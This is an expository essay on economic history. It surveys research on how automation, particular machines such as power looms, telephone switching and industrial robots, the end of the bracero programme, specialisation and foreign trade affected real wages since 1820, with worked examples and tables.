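The choice of units involves an economic assumption. In the formula, a more automated economy and a less automated one produce the same output at one unit of capital per unit of labour. If capital is measured in dollars and labour in hours, automation therefore raises output whenever there is more than one dollar of capital per hour worked. In the task model's worked example, a unit of capital had a clear meaning because one machine could do the work of one person, but a dollar of capital has no such meaning.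 Autor and Kausik do not defend the choice or test another.

The 15.7% and −6.1% figures therefore deserve little weight. The theoretical point is sound, since task models also show that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share. Autor and Kausik add that this applies only when technology causes the share to fall. If it falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too, with no gain in output to offset the loss.

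### Displaced work and new work

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much labour demand machines had displaced and how much new tasks had created. They used changes in labour's share within each American industry, after allowing for changes in the cost of labour relative to capital. They inferred that machines had taken over tasks in industries where the share fell, and that people had gained new tasks where it rose.

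| Period | Displacement, effect on labour demand a year | New tasks, effect on labour demand a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

For the first forty years, the two effects cancelled out. Over the next thirty, the difference between them reduced labour demand by about a tenth. Neither column of the table includes the productivity effect of cheaper production, so a net loss there does not mean that wages fell.

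Acemoglu and Restrepo cannot observe tasks directly, so they assume that within any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. If an industry does both, the effects partly cancel out and the estimates understate each. Weaker unions or greater market power can also reduce an industry's labour share, and their method may count that reduction as displacement.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues traced when new job titles entered the US Census Bureau's lists of occupations, and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that had not existed in 1940. Using patents, they also found that inventions that complement an occupation's output increased demand for its workers, while inventions that automate its tasks reduced it. The negative effect of automation on demand grew after 1980, but the positive effect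 of complementary inventions did not.

The 60% is a share of jobs, so it doesn't measure how much new kinds of work added to wages. Some of the people in these jobs would have found other work if the jobs had never been invented, perhaps at similar pay. But the figure does suggest how much might be missed by a list of only the tasks that existed in 1950.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used language models to measure workers' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries. According to their abstract, reproduced in Lewis's *Real Work* (2025), technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations and those requiring more education. This helps explain who gained from new technology, but not how much it raised average pay.

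### Why the estimates cannot be added

These numbers are shares of different things, and they overlap.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | at least 87% | TFP growth lost if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950 |
| Autor and Kausik | 15.7% | Wage growth from 1954 to 2019 credited to a falling labour share |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 0.48% to 0.70% a year | Labour demand lost to displacement, before any productivity gain |
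| Autor, Chin and colleagues | about 60% | Workers in 2018 whose kind of job was new since 1940 |

Adding 87% and 15.7% would count the same automation twice, because Autor and Kausik list TFP growth as a separate source of higher wages, while Jones and Tonetti credit most TFP growth to automation.

The shares of growth credited to different causes may not add up to 100%, even when they answer the same question, because the causes often depend on one another. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, for example, machines can at first do half of all tasks, and there is one machine per worker. A century later, machines can do 90% of tasks, and there are 162 per worker. The table shows what happens if only one of these changes takes place.

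| What changes over the century | Output per worker at the start | Output per worker at the end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 66.7 | 3.6% |
| Only the number of machines | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.7% |
| Only the tasks machines can do | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |

Removing new automation eliminates about 80% of annual growth, and removing the extra machines eliminates all of it. These shares add up to 180% because much of the growth depends on both. Without new automation, the half of the tasks that people do limits output even as firms add machines. Firms also gain nothing from automating more tasks unless the number of machines grows, because a machine otherwise costs as much as a worker.

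Likewise, if the 87% estimate is right, most TFP growth since 1950 could not have happened without new automation. Other causes may still have contributed more than 13% between them, because removing one of them might also have eliminated most of the growth. Schooling is a likely candidate. Growth accounting credits it with only about a tenth of the growth in output per hour, because the method counts only what education adds to workers' own output. It leaves out the possibility that a country with the schools of 1820 could not have designed or maintained modern machines.

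None of the four estimates goes back to 1900, let alone 1820. In Officer's series, the real hourly pay of American factory workers rose about 16-fold between 1820 and 1950, then less than doubled between 1950 and 2006. Jones and Tonetti's data therefore begin after most of the rise had happened. Extending their method to the earlier period would require an estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks in the age of steam and early electric power, and reliable figures for capital and income shares.

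## What happened to pay when particular machines arrived?

Studies of a single machine can sometimes separate the people it replaced from everyone else, which estimates for a whole economy cannot do. In the clearest cases, people already doing the work lost pay or stopped working, and many had not recovered ten years later. Younger people who might once have entered the same trade fared better where other kinds of work were growing. Researchers have more difficulty establishing whether a machine raised or lowered pay across a whole country, because cheaper goods also benefit the places they use for comparison.

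### Handloom weavers

Handloom weavers in the British cotton industry earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, according to figures from the statistician George Wood that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Cotton factory workers, the nearest comparison group, earned just over 120 pence in both years, so a general fall in money wages cannot explain the weavers' loss. Most of the fall came when few power looms were running, although Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for it.

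| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Handloom weavers' weekly pay | Cotton factory workers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 240 pence | 121 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence | 124 pence |
| 1833 | 213,000 | at least 100,000 | 75 pence (in 1830) | – |

Weavers' pay had started to fall even earlier. By some accounts they earned as much as 40 shillings (480 pence) a week in the trade's best years, between about 1780 and 1800. Piece rates for weaving muslin at Bolton fell from 1800, when almost every cotton weaver in Britain still worked by hand. Pay fell steeply again as the war with France ended. A weaving family near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, but only 24 in 1817 and 23 in 1820.

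The early power looms were hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast. If the average power loom in 1820 did the work of three handlooms, all 14,150 did the work of about 42,000 weavers. Between 1806 and 1820, 56,000 more people took up handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Existing weavers also seem to have worked longer hours to make up for lower rates, which added more cloth to the market. Soldiers who came home after the war were looking for work as well.

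New weavers and the post-war slump therefore probably did more than the power loom to cut pay before 1820. The loom's main effect came afterwards, when it stopped pay from recovering and then destroyed the trade. Only 40,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850, and 3,000 in 1862. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, also dates the loom's decisive effect on wages to after 1820. Low pay may have delayed the loom's adoption. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, notes that weavers of cheap cloth cost employers so little that replacing them with machines saved hardly any money.

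Weavers had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, and no other local industry was booming. Some weavers also preferred poverty at home to factory discipline. Factory employment later grew quickly, reaching 331,000 by 1850, but many of the jobs went to women and children. Factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850, even though average British wages were growing by the 1830s.

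All these pay figures are rough. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so weekly earnings varied with how much each person wove, and some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help. Every group of cotton weavers that went through the slump also faced the power loom, so historians cannot measure the two effects separately.

### Steam engines in France

French evidence from a few decades later is much more favourable to machines. *The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2023) compares industries in France's first two national industrial censuses. The first dates from the 1840s, when steam was just beginning to spread, and the second from the 1860s, when it was more common, according to the Economic History Society's summary of the research, *The labour market causes and consequences of general purpose technological progress*. Wages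 and employment grew significantly more in industries that adopted steam than in those that did not.

The main worry is that the two groups of industries already differed before steam was adopted. An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of mechanisation on wages and employment*, reports that industries with many workers and high wages were more likely to go on to adopt steam. Their owners apparently hoped to save on labour, but these industries might have grown faster even without steam.

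In the newest version, *Labour-Friendly Steam Power*, Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2026) try to solve this problem by focusing on two reasons to adopt steam that had nothing to do with how well an industry was doing. Steam suited some industries' processes better than others', and local energy costs gave some places more reason to replace water power with steam. They again find that steam created jobs and raised wages.

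This is good evidence that steam helped workers in the industries that used it, but weaker evidence about machines that replace people. A steam engine that replaces a water wheel doesn't take over any human task. In the task model, it is closer to improving an existing machine, which always raises demand for labour. The censuses also describe industries rather than individuals. If a workshop dismissed a craftsman and hired two better-paid mechanics, its average pay and employment would rise, whatever happened to the craftsman.

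### Hand and machine methods in American manufacturing

In 1894 the US Congress ordered an investigation of how machinery affected labour. The resulting study, the Department of Labor's *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), compared how workers made the same product by hand and by machine, one operation at a time. Atack, Margo and Rhode recount in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2021) that the labour commissioner Carroll Wright had already warned Congress in 1886 about the "temporary displacement of labor".

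Historians have long believed that factories replaced craft workers with less skilled operatives and a few mechanics to look after the machines. In *Deskilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode use the 1899 study to estimate how much of this change came from powered machinery. Steam and water power reduced the skill that work required, but they explain only 7% to 15% of the total reduction.

At least 85% of the reduction therefore had some other cause. The obvious candidate is a finer division of labour, in which an employer splits a craft into simple steps and hires a different person for each, which a factory could do without any engine. A shoemaker who lost his living to a shoe factory may have lost it mostly because of how the factory organised work.

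The study can show that machine methods needed fewer craftsmen, but not what displaced craftsmen earned afterwards. Less skilled work does not necessarily mean lower pay for everyone, since a labourer who became a machine operative may have earned more than before. In *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820-1940*, Atack, Margo and Rhode describe the usual view that wage inequality in manufacturing rose from the early nineteenth century and then fell before the Second World War.

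### Telephone operators

The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges provides much better evidence about individuals. In the early twentieth century, operators connected each call by hand, and the job was among the most common for young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network.

Cities mechanised at different times, so in *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared women in cities that had mechanised with women in cities that had not yet. They looked separately at the operators who were already working and at young women who reached working age afterwards.

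The existing operators did worst. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paying occupation or not working at all. Feigenbaum and Gross found this by following individual women from one census to the next. Because most women changed their surnames when they married, the researchers used family trees to link their records.

Later generations of young women were as likely to have a job as they would have been without the machines, even though most operators' jobs had gone. More of them took clerical jobs, which required similar skill, and others took less skilled service jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross note that some of these jobs were in new categories of work.

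The main weakness for a history of wages is that the census did not record wages until 1940, so the results show movement between better-paid and worse-paid occupations but not changes in what each woman earned. Pay among later entrants could also have fallen without a fall in their employment, because service jobs replaced some of the operators' jobs.

### Industrial robots

The best-known modern study, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), finds that robots lowered American wages. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several kinds of manual work, such as welding and packaging, without an operator. The study estimated how robots affected local pay between 1990 and 2007, when the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers.

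Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how exposed each area was from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

For example, suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 30% of its jobs in carmaking has an exposure of 6, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.2.

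American firms may have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in other rich countries to predict their spread in the United States. An area with average exposure to robots had wages 0.73% lower than an area with none, and the share of its population in work was 0.37 percentage points lower. The losses were largest in manufacturing and among people without a college degree. No occupation or level of education had offsetting job gains.

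The areas more exposed to robots had not been doing worse than other areas between 1970 and 1990, which supports the result. But firms that bought robots may have bought other labour-saving equipment at the same time, in which case the estimates also include the effects of that equipment.

Studies of other countries often reach different conclusions. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) contrasts the American findings with work by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues on Germany, where robots also destroyed manufacturing jobs but local business services added enough jobs to offset the loss. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced employment among low-skilled workers.

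Two reviews pooled estimates of how robots affect wages, and both found an average effect close to zero. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 195 estimates from 19 studies, and *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 studies.

The reviews disagree about the United States. Guarascio and colleagues find harmful effects there, in manufacturing, and among middle-skilled workers. Jurkat and colleagues find no economically significant effect on wages in any group of countries, and evidence that researchers studying the United States tend to select negative results. The American loss may therefore be smaller than the most cited estimate. Some workers could still have serious losses when the average effect is near zero, because most people in any area do not work near a robot.

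### Farms that lost their workers

Unlike the earlier cases, which began with a new machine, this one began when the American government cut the supply of farm workers in the 1960s and farmers had to adjust. Under the bracero programme, Mexican labourers had come to the United States for seasonal farm work since 1942, nearly half a million a year at its height. The government ended the programme in December 1964, largely to raise the pay of American farm workers.

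Farm wages rose in 1965, and officials claimed success without checking whether wages had also risen in states that had never used braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) made that comparison in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, using records from government archives. In the six states that relied most on braceros, the programme had supplied about a third of seasonal farm workers.

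| Group of states | Rise in real farm wages, 1964–1969 |
|---|---|
| Six states with many braceros | about 14% |
| 17 states with a few | about 14% |
| 23 states with none | about 21% |

The figures come from *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), an NBER summary of the research. The change also did not raise employment of American farm workers.

Clemens and colleagues calculated three possible effects on wages in a state where braceros made up 30% of farm workers. Wages would rise by about 12% if farmers could not adjust at all, by about 3% if they could buy more equipment but had to keep their existing methods and crops, and not at all if they changed methods or crops. The evidence rules out the first two with reasonable confidence and is consistent with the third.

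When a machine can do the same job, a shortage of workers can lead to more machines instead of higher pay. Suppose picking a ton of tomatoes by hand takes ten hours, and harvesting it by machine costs $15. At a wage of $1.50 an hour, the two methods cost the same. If a shortage of pickers pushes the wage above $1.50, farmers switch to machines until demand for pickers has fallen enough to bring the wage back down.

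Farmers quickly mechanised tomatoes, sugar beet and cotton. They cut production of crops that had no suitable machine, often permanently. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that inventions increased sharply for the crops that had lost the most labour. Changes in farm values imply that farm owners still lost overall.

The end of the bracero programme supports John Hicks's view that expensive labour encourages labour-saving invention, but it also shows that mechanisation can prevent a shortage of workers from raising pay.

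The result could be wrong if ending the programme raised farm wages even in states without braceros, perhaps because employers there had kept pay down by threatening to hire them. Clemens and colleagues doubt this, because the threat should have been more credible in states with a few braceros than in states with none, yet using either group for comparison gives much the same answer. Illegal migration is also unlikely to explain the result, since the number of Mexicans caught by border guards barely rose for several years.

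### Who lost, and where new work appeared

| Case | Who lost | For how long | Where jobs or pay grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Handloom weavers | Until the trade had almost disappeared, by 1862 | Cotton factories, with little growth in real pay before 1850 |
| Telephone switching | Operators already in work | At least ten years | Clerical and service jobs, for later entrants |
| Robots in the United States | Mainly factory workers without degrees | At least until 2007, when the study ends | No offsetting growth found in exposed areas |
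| Robots in Germany | Manufacturing, which lost jobs | Not established | Local business services |
| Steam in France | Not recorded | Not recorded | The industries that adopted steam |

The amount of labour a machine saves is a poor guide to the harm it does to workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 hours by about 1795, a reduction of more than 99% and far greater than the power loom achieved. Yet workers' attacks on cotton-spinning machines stopped after 1779, which the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, attributed to the boom in weaving. Weavers later had no similarly booming trade to move into.

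The telephone study suggests that a worker's age matters too. A girl leaving school could train for an office job instead of the exchange, but an experienced operator had spent years learning a skill that few other employers wanted. So a trade's decline can do little harm if it is slow enough for older workers to retire and younger ones to choose something else. In handloom weaving, by contrast, people kept joining the trade while pay was falling.

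### What comparisons between places leave out

None of these comparisons measures the gain to the whole economy from cheaper goods. Suppose robots make goods cheaper everywhere, which raises real pay in every town by G%, but also lower pay in each town in proportion to its exposure:

change in real pay = G − b × exposure

A town with an exposure of one differs from a town with an exposure of zero by −b, because both towns receive G and it cancels out. In the table, b is 0.73, to match the American estimate.

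| Gain from cheaper goods (G) | Exposed town | Unexposed town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.73% | 0% | −0.73% |
| 1% | +0.27% | +1% | −0.73% |

Robots reduce average pay in the first row and increase it in the second, but a researcher comparing the towns would get the same answer in both cases. Tracking pay in both towns over time does not help much, because G is then mixed up with all other national changes.

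Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the missing gain with a model of trade between areas. Including it reduces the estimated wage loss for each extra robot per thousand workers from 0.73% to about 0.5%, and the 2020 version of their paper *Robots and Jobs* puts the loss at 0.42%. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about how much robots cut costs and how readily buyers switch between goods.

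Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates and found that robots had so far raised productivity only slightly, if at all. Any gain from cheaper goods may therefore be small.

Comparisons can also exaggerate a machine's benefits. Suppose a French mill with a steam engine takes customers from a mill without one, so the first hires ten people and the second dismisses ten. Employment at the first mill rises by 20 jobs relative to the second, although total employment has not changed. Comparisons can understate losses when workers move. Workers who leave a town with many robots compete for jobs elsewhere, which lowers pay in the places they move to and narrows the gap with the town they left.

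The gain from cheaper goods was probably much larger for cotton than for robots, because spinning machines saved so much labour. But clothing was a small part of British workers' spending, and much of the cloth was exported, so many of the people who gained from cheap cloth lived in other countries. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports by value in the mid-1780s to 42% in 1814–16.

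## How much is owed to specialisation and trade?

Foreign trade explains only a small part of the rise in real wages since 1820. In one comparison, the average country earns between 5% and 50% more than it would without trade, depending on the model, whereas British real earnings rose 11-fold. Specialisation as a whole must have contributed much more, because most of it happens within countries. But economists have no good way to separate its effect from that of the machines that came with it.

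### Two reasons to specialise

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small workshop where ten men divided the work of making pins. One drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on. Together they made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could hardly have made 20. He credited the speed that workers gain through practice, the time saved by not switching between jobs, and machines suited to a single step.

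The gain depends on how many pins people buy. A town that buys 4,800 pins a day needs the output of only one man from Smith's workshop, but one man cannot divide the work. If a canal connects the town to nine others of the same size, all ten can buy from a single workshop. Each time the market grows, producers can divide the work further or buy tools that a smaller business would often leave idle.

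David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage explains why people gain from trade even if nobody becomes more productive and one side is better at everything. Suppose that in ten days Ada can bake 120 loaves or sew 60 shirts, while Ben can bake 40 loaves or sew 10 shirts. Ada is better at both, but she gives up only two loaves to sew a shirt, while Ben gives up four.

On their own, Ada and Ben each spend five days baking and five sewing. If they trade, Ben bakes for all ten days, while Ada bakes for three and a half and sews for six and a half. Ben then gives Ada 18 loaves for six shirts.

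| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 loaves, 30 shirts | 60 loaves, 33 shirts |
| Ben | 20 loaves, 5 shirts | 22 loaves, 6 shirts |

Both end up with more, although neither works longer or faster. But Ben remains much poorer than Ada, because trade doesn't change how much he can bake in a day. Once each person does the work that suits them best, comparative advantage brings no further gain unless their abilities or the terms of trade change. Smith's kind of specialisation can keep raising output per worker as markets grow, so it is a more plausible source of two centuries of wage growth.

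### What a country gains from foreign trade

Economists often estimate the gain from foreign trade, compared with having none, using a short formula:

gain = λ^(−1/ε) − 1

Here λ is the share of spending on home-produced goods, and ε is the trade elasticity. If the cost of trading rises by 1%, imports fall by about ε% relative to purchases of home goods. A high elasticity means home goods are close substitutes for imports, so a country would lose little by giving up imports.

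Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that the same formula gives the gains from trade in several models with different explanations for why countries trade. It uses the share of spending that goes to imports and the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs. In 2000, imports made up 7% of American spending. With an elasticity between 5 and 10, the formula implies that American income would have been 0.7% to 1.4% lower without trade.

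The table uses an elasticity of 5. Its last column assumes that bought-in materials and parts make up half of producers' costs, which doubles the exponent.

| Share of spending on home goods | Gain from trade | Gain if half of costs are materials and parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 32% |

These gains are tiny compared with the growth of wages. The basic formula would produce an 11-fold rise only if a country spent about 1/160,000 of its income on its own goods.

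### What the formula leaves out

Trade in materials and parts, which economists call intermediate goods, increases the gain from trade because cheaper imports lower the cost of producing at home. A cheaper imported bearing, for example, lowers the cost of a home-built machine and of whatever that machine makes. The gain is also larger if some goods are hard to produce at home. A country might manage without foreign shoes but not without foreign oil, and an average across all goods doesn't show this difference.

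Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, added these features one at a time, using 2008 data from the European Union and other large economies. The last column below applies each average loss to Britain's 11-fold rise in real earnings, as if all the gains from trade had arrived after 1820.

| Model | Average income lost without trade | What an 11-fold rise would have been |
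|---|---|---|
| One kind of good | 4.4% | 10.5-fold |
| Many industries | 15.3% | 9.3-fold |
| Many industries and intermediate goods | 27.1% | 8.0-fold |
| The same, with larger markets supporting more varieties of goods | 32.3% | 7.4-fold |

Even the largest of these losses would leave most of the rise in real wages, and the calculation overstates trade's contribution to that rise because Britain already traded heavily in 1820. For the United States, the loss is only 8% to 9% in the richer models.

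The larger estimates are also less secure. They depend on the assumption that people always spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's goods, so a single product that a country cannot make can produce an enormous estimated loss. To get the 32.3%, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare had to replace each industry's actual mix of intermediate goods with an average mix, because with the actual mix their model gave no finite answer for any country.

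None of these models allows trade to change what people know. A firm that exports may learn from foreign customers, and local engineers may learn from imported machinery how to build their own. Economists have to compare incomes directly to capture effects like these. Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer did so in 1999, using geography to predict how much each country would trade, since a country's location does not depend on its income. They found that trade raises income, but acknowledged that they could not identify how with their method.

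For the history of wages, the formula's most serious omission is specialisation within a country. It counts a French car sold in Germany as trade, but not a Michigan car sold in Texas. If every American state became a separate country, the measured gains from trade would jump even though nobody's work had changed. The formula also leaves out trade between a surgeon, a lorry driver and an accountant in the same city, who depend on one another's specialised work.

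### Japan's opening after 1859

Japan provides an unusually clear test of comparative advantage, because it went from almost no foreign trade to almost free trade within seven years. From 1639 its rulers allowed only a few Dutch and Chinese ships to trade. After an American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan agreed to open its ports from July 1859. By 1866 Western governments had forced it to limit import tariffs to 5%.

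Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what trade could have provided. They took Japan's imports and exports for 1868–75, scaled them down to allow for economic growth since the early 1850s, and valued them at the prices Japanese people had paid before the country opened to trade. If Japan exported silk worth 100 coins at those old prices and imported cloth worth 130, it gained at most 30 coins from trade. The gain could have been smaller because producing more silk for export may have raised the cost of making it.

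Bernhofen and Brown conclude that trade would have raised Japan's income by at most 8% or 9%. The gain was about 0.22 gold ryō per person, when output per person was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō. Their later summary, *Gains from trade* (2017), puts the gain at about 7%.

Nearly two-thirds of the gain in the 2005 estimate came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep and its gun-making had stagnated for two centuries, so these goods had no ordinary Japanese price. Bernhofen and Brown based their estimate of what buyers would have paid on the few pieces that Dutch and Chinese merchants had brought in, so the total depends heavily on a handful of old cargoes.

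J. Richard Huber's earlier estimate was far higher, at up to 65%. Huber compared urban wages in 1845 with those in the late 1870s, by which time Japan had begun to import Western technology as well as goods. Bernhofen and Brown chose their period to exclude that technology, and expect the longer-run effects of trade to be much larger than the gain they measured. Huber's wage figures also conflict with later research by Osamu Saito, who found that real wages did not rise over the period and that those of urban day labourers may have halved. Trade can therefore raise national income while many workers get poorer.

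### American railways and the size of the market

Researchers can use railways to study trade within a country. The economist Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that the United States would have lost only 2.7% of its output in 1890 without railways, mainly from the higher cost of moving goods by wagon and boat.

A new railway line can also help places it does not pass through, by connecting them to more distant customers. To account for this, Donaldson and Hornbeck measured each county's "market access" in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). Market access depends on the size of every other market and the cost of reaching it. They estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have lowered the value of farmland by 60%, a large loss for landowners but equivalent to only 3.2% of national output.

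Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, extended the method to manufacturing and found a larger effect. Counties whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than others' between 1860 and 1880 had 20% more growth in productivity, measured as the value of output minus the cost of inputs. Because railways may have been built in places that were growing anyway, Hornbeck and Rotemberg controlled for lines built nearby and relied on changes further away.

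Their explanation is that American factories were too small. On average, manufacturers spent 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for each dollar of goods they sold. So if a railway led a factory to expand, an extra 80 cents of inputs produced about a dollar of output. Fogel's method misses this gain because it assumes the inputs were already worth a full dollar elsewhere.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railways if the population had stayed the same. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for higher transport costs brings the total to about 8%. They also report a much larger loss of 27%, but that figure is of little use for judging the effect on wages, because the calculation lets the population fall until the remaining workers are as well off as before. Much of the lost output is therefore what the missing people would have produced.

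The results are weaker evidence for Smith's theory than they may appear. Better-connected counties produced more of everything, without concentrating on fewer industries or moving from farming to manufacturing. Most of their gain came from using more labour, materials and capital, and little from producing more with the same inputs. Work may still have become more specialised within each factory, but county totals do not measure this.

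### Cheap grain and British wages

Railways and steamships also brought American grain to Europe. After Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, its wheat imports grew from 1.4 million quarters (a quarter was eight bushels) to 9 million in 1871, and rose another 77% by 1901. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) finds that the price of wheat relative to livestock products such as meat and dairy fell by 15% by 1871 and a further 26% by 1901. By then the Americas supplied 95% of Britain's imported wheat.

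The two falls together lowered the relative price of wheat by 37%. If bread took a fifth of a working family's budget and its price fell by as much, the family's real wage would have risen by roughly 8%. That would have helped a poor household, but it was small compared with the overall rise in British real earnings, which was about half between 1873 and 1913 alone.

The losses fell mainly on wheat-growing areas. Heblich and colleagues compared more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales by how well their soil and climate suited wheat. Before 1846, the parishes best suited to wheat had grown at similar rates to the others. By 1901, their population was 18% lower and their property values 24% lower than if they had kept pace. Many farm workers left for the towns, but landlords could not move their land. In a 2025 version of the paper, Heblich and colleagues describe the overall gain as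 modest and the redistribution as much larger.

O'Rourke (1997), in *The European grain invasion, 1870-1913*, finds that cheap grain raised real wages in Britain but lowered them elsewhere in Europe. A likely reason is that Britain had relatively few farm workers by then, so most of its workers bought grain but did not depend on it for a living. In countries where more people worked on farms, lower demand for their labour could outweigh the benefit of cheaper bread.

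Migration could limit the harm from import competition. *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, by Bräuer and Kersting, finds that competition from American grain reduced employment and total income in the affected areas of Prussia, but not income per person, because so many people left.

### Did trade bring British and American wages together?

Trade can make wages in two countries more similar even if nobody moves between them. America had plenty of land and few workers, while Britain had the reverse. When America exported grain, demand for its land rose. Britain could then use less land for grain and more labour for manufactured exports, which raised British wages relative to rents. The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin developed this theory in the early twentieth century.

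Land rents and wages moved as the theory predicts. *Factor Price Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century* (O'Rourke, Taylor and Williamson, 1996) finds that wages rose sharply relative to rents in Europe and collapsed relative to rents in the Americas and Australasia. American workers' wages could still grow in absolute terms, since the finding is about wages relative to land rents.

*Were Heckscher and Ohlin Right?* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 1992) attributes at least half of the narrowing of the British-American real wage gap from 1870 to 1913 to converging goods prices. The published version, *Late Nineteenth-Century Anglo-American Factor-Price Convergence* (1994), more cautiously credits trade with "a significant share".

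Whether the gap between British and American real wages narrowed depends on the wage series. O'Rourke and Williamson use Williamson's estimates for unskilled workers, adjusted for differences in living costs. In the Feinstein and Officer series, British real earnings rose about 1.5-fold over roughly the same years, while American factory workers' real hourly pay rose 2.3-fold, which would have widened the gap. Shorter working hours can explain only part of the difference. Unskilled workers may have fared differently from factory workers as a whole, but the narrowing, half of which is credited to trade, does not appear in this other evidence.

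Migration worked in the same direction as trade. When millions of Europeans crossed the Atlantic, labour became scarcer in the places they left and more plentiful where they arrived. Alan Taylor and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration* (1997) that migration could account for a very large part of the convergence in real wages among the countries they studied. Migrants gained most, but a wage series that follows one country's workers does not capture the gain from moving to another country.

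Wage convergence also differs from wage growth. If trade raises British wages by 10% and lowers American ones by 10%, the gap shrinks, but the average may hardly change. Trade can therefore explain a large share of convergence but only a small share of the long-run rise in pay.

### Chinese imports and American pay

The best-known modern losses from trade followed the rapid growth of Chinese exports after 1990. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas whose industries faced much Chinese competition with areas whose industries faced little. To exclude the effect of changes in American demand, they used China's sales to other rich countries to predict the growth of American imports from China.

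An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered an area's average weekly pay by about 0.75 per cent. Pay fell mainly outside manufacturing, where people who had lost factory jobs were looking for work. Within manufacturing, employment fell but average pay did not measurably change, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

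Like the studies of robots, this one leaves out how cheaper goods benefit the whole country. In 2019, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro included that benefit in a model of trade and migration between areas, and found that the United States gained overall.

Lower trade costs raise the purchasing power of rich and poor American households by a similar percentage, contrary to the common argument that cheap imports help the poor most. Borusyak and Jaravel, in *The Distributional Effects of Trade*, linked American spending surveys to customs records and found that imports make up about the same share of spending at every level of income. Displaced factory workers therefore get no larger a percentage gain from cheaper imports than anyone else to offset their lower pay.

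### Did trade hold back industry in poorer regions?

Nineteenth-century trade may also have slowed wage growth in poorer countries by steering them away from industry. Indian weavers had supplied cloth to much of the world, but British factories took over their export markets and then much of their home market. In *Trade and Poverty* (2011), Jeffrey Williamson argues that the high prices of cotton, sugar and other raw materials drew workers and capital in poorer countries out of manufacturing. These countries gained income at first but lost the industries in which productivity later grew fastest.

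Specialisation could hold back a country's long-run growth even if everyone chose the most profitable work available. Suppose a country can earn 10% more by growing cotton than by spinning it, but spinners become 2% more productive each year and cotton growers do not. Spinning would overtake cotton growing within five years. But it would not pay any single spinner to wait if the skills come from the growth of the whole industry and rivals can copy them.

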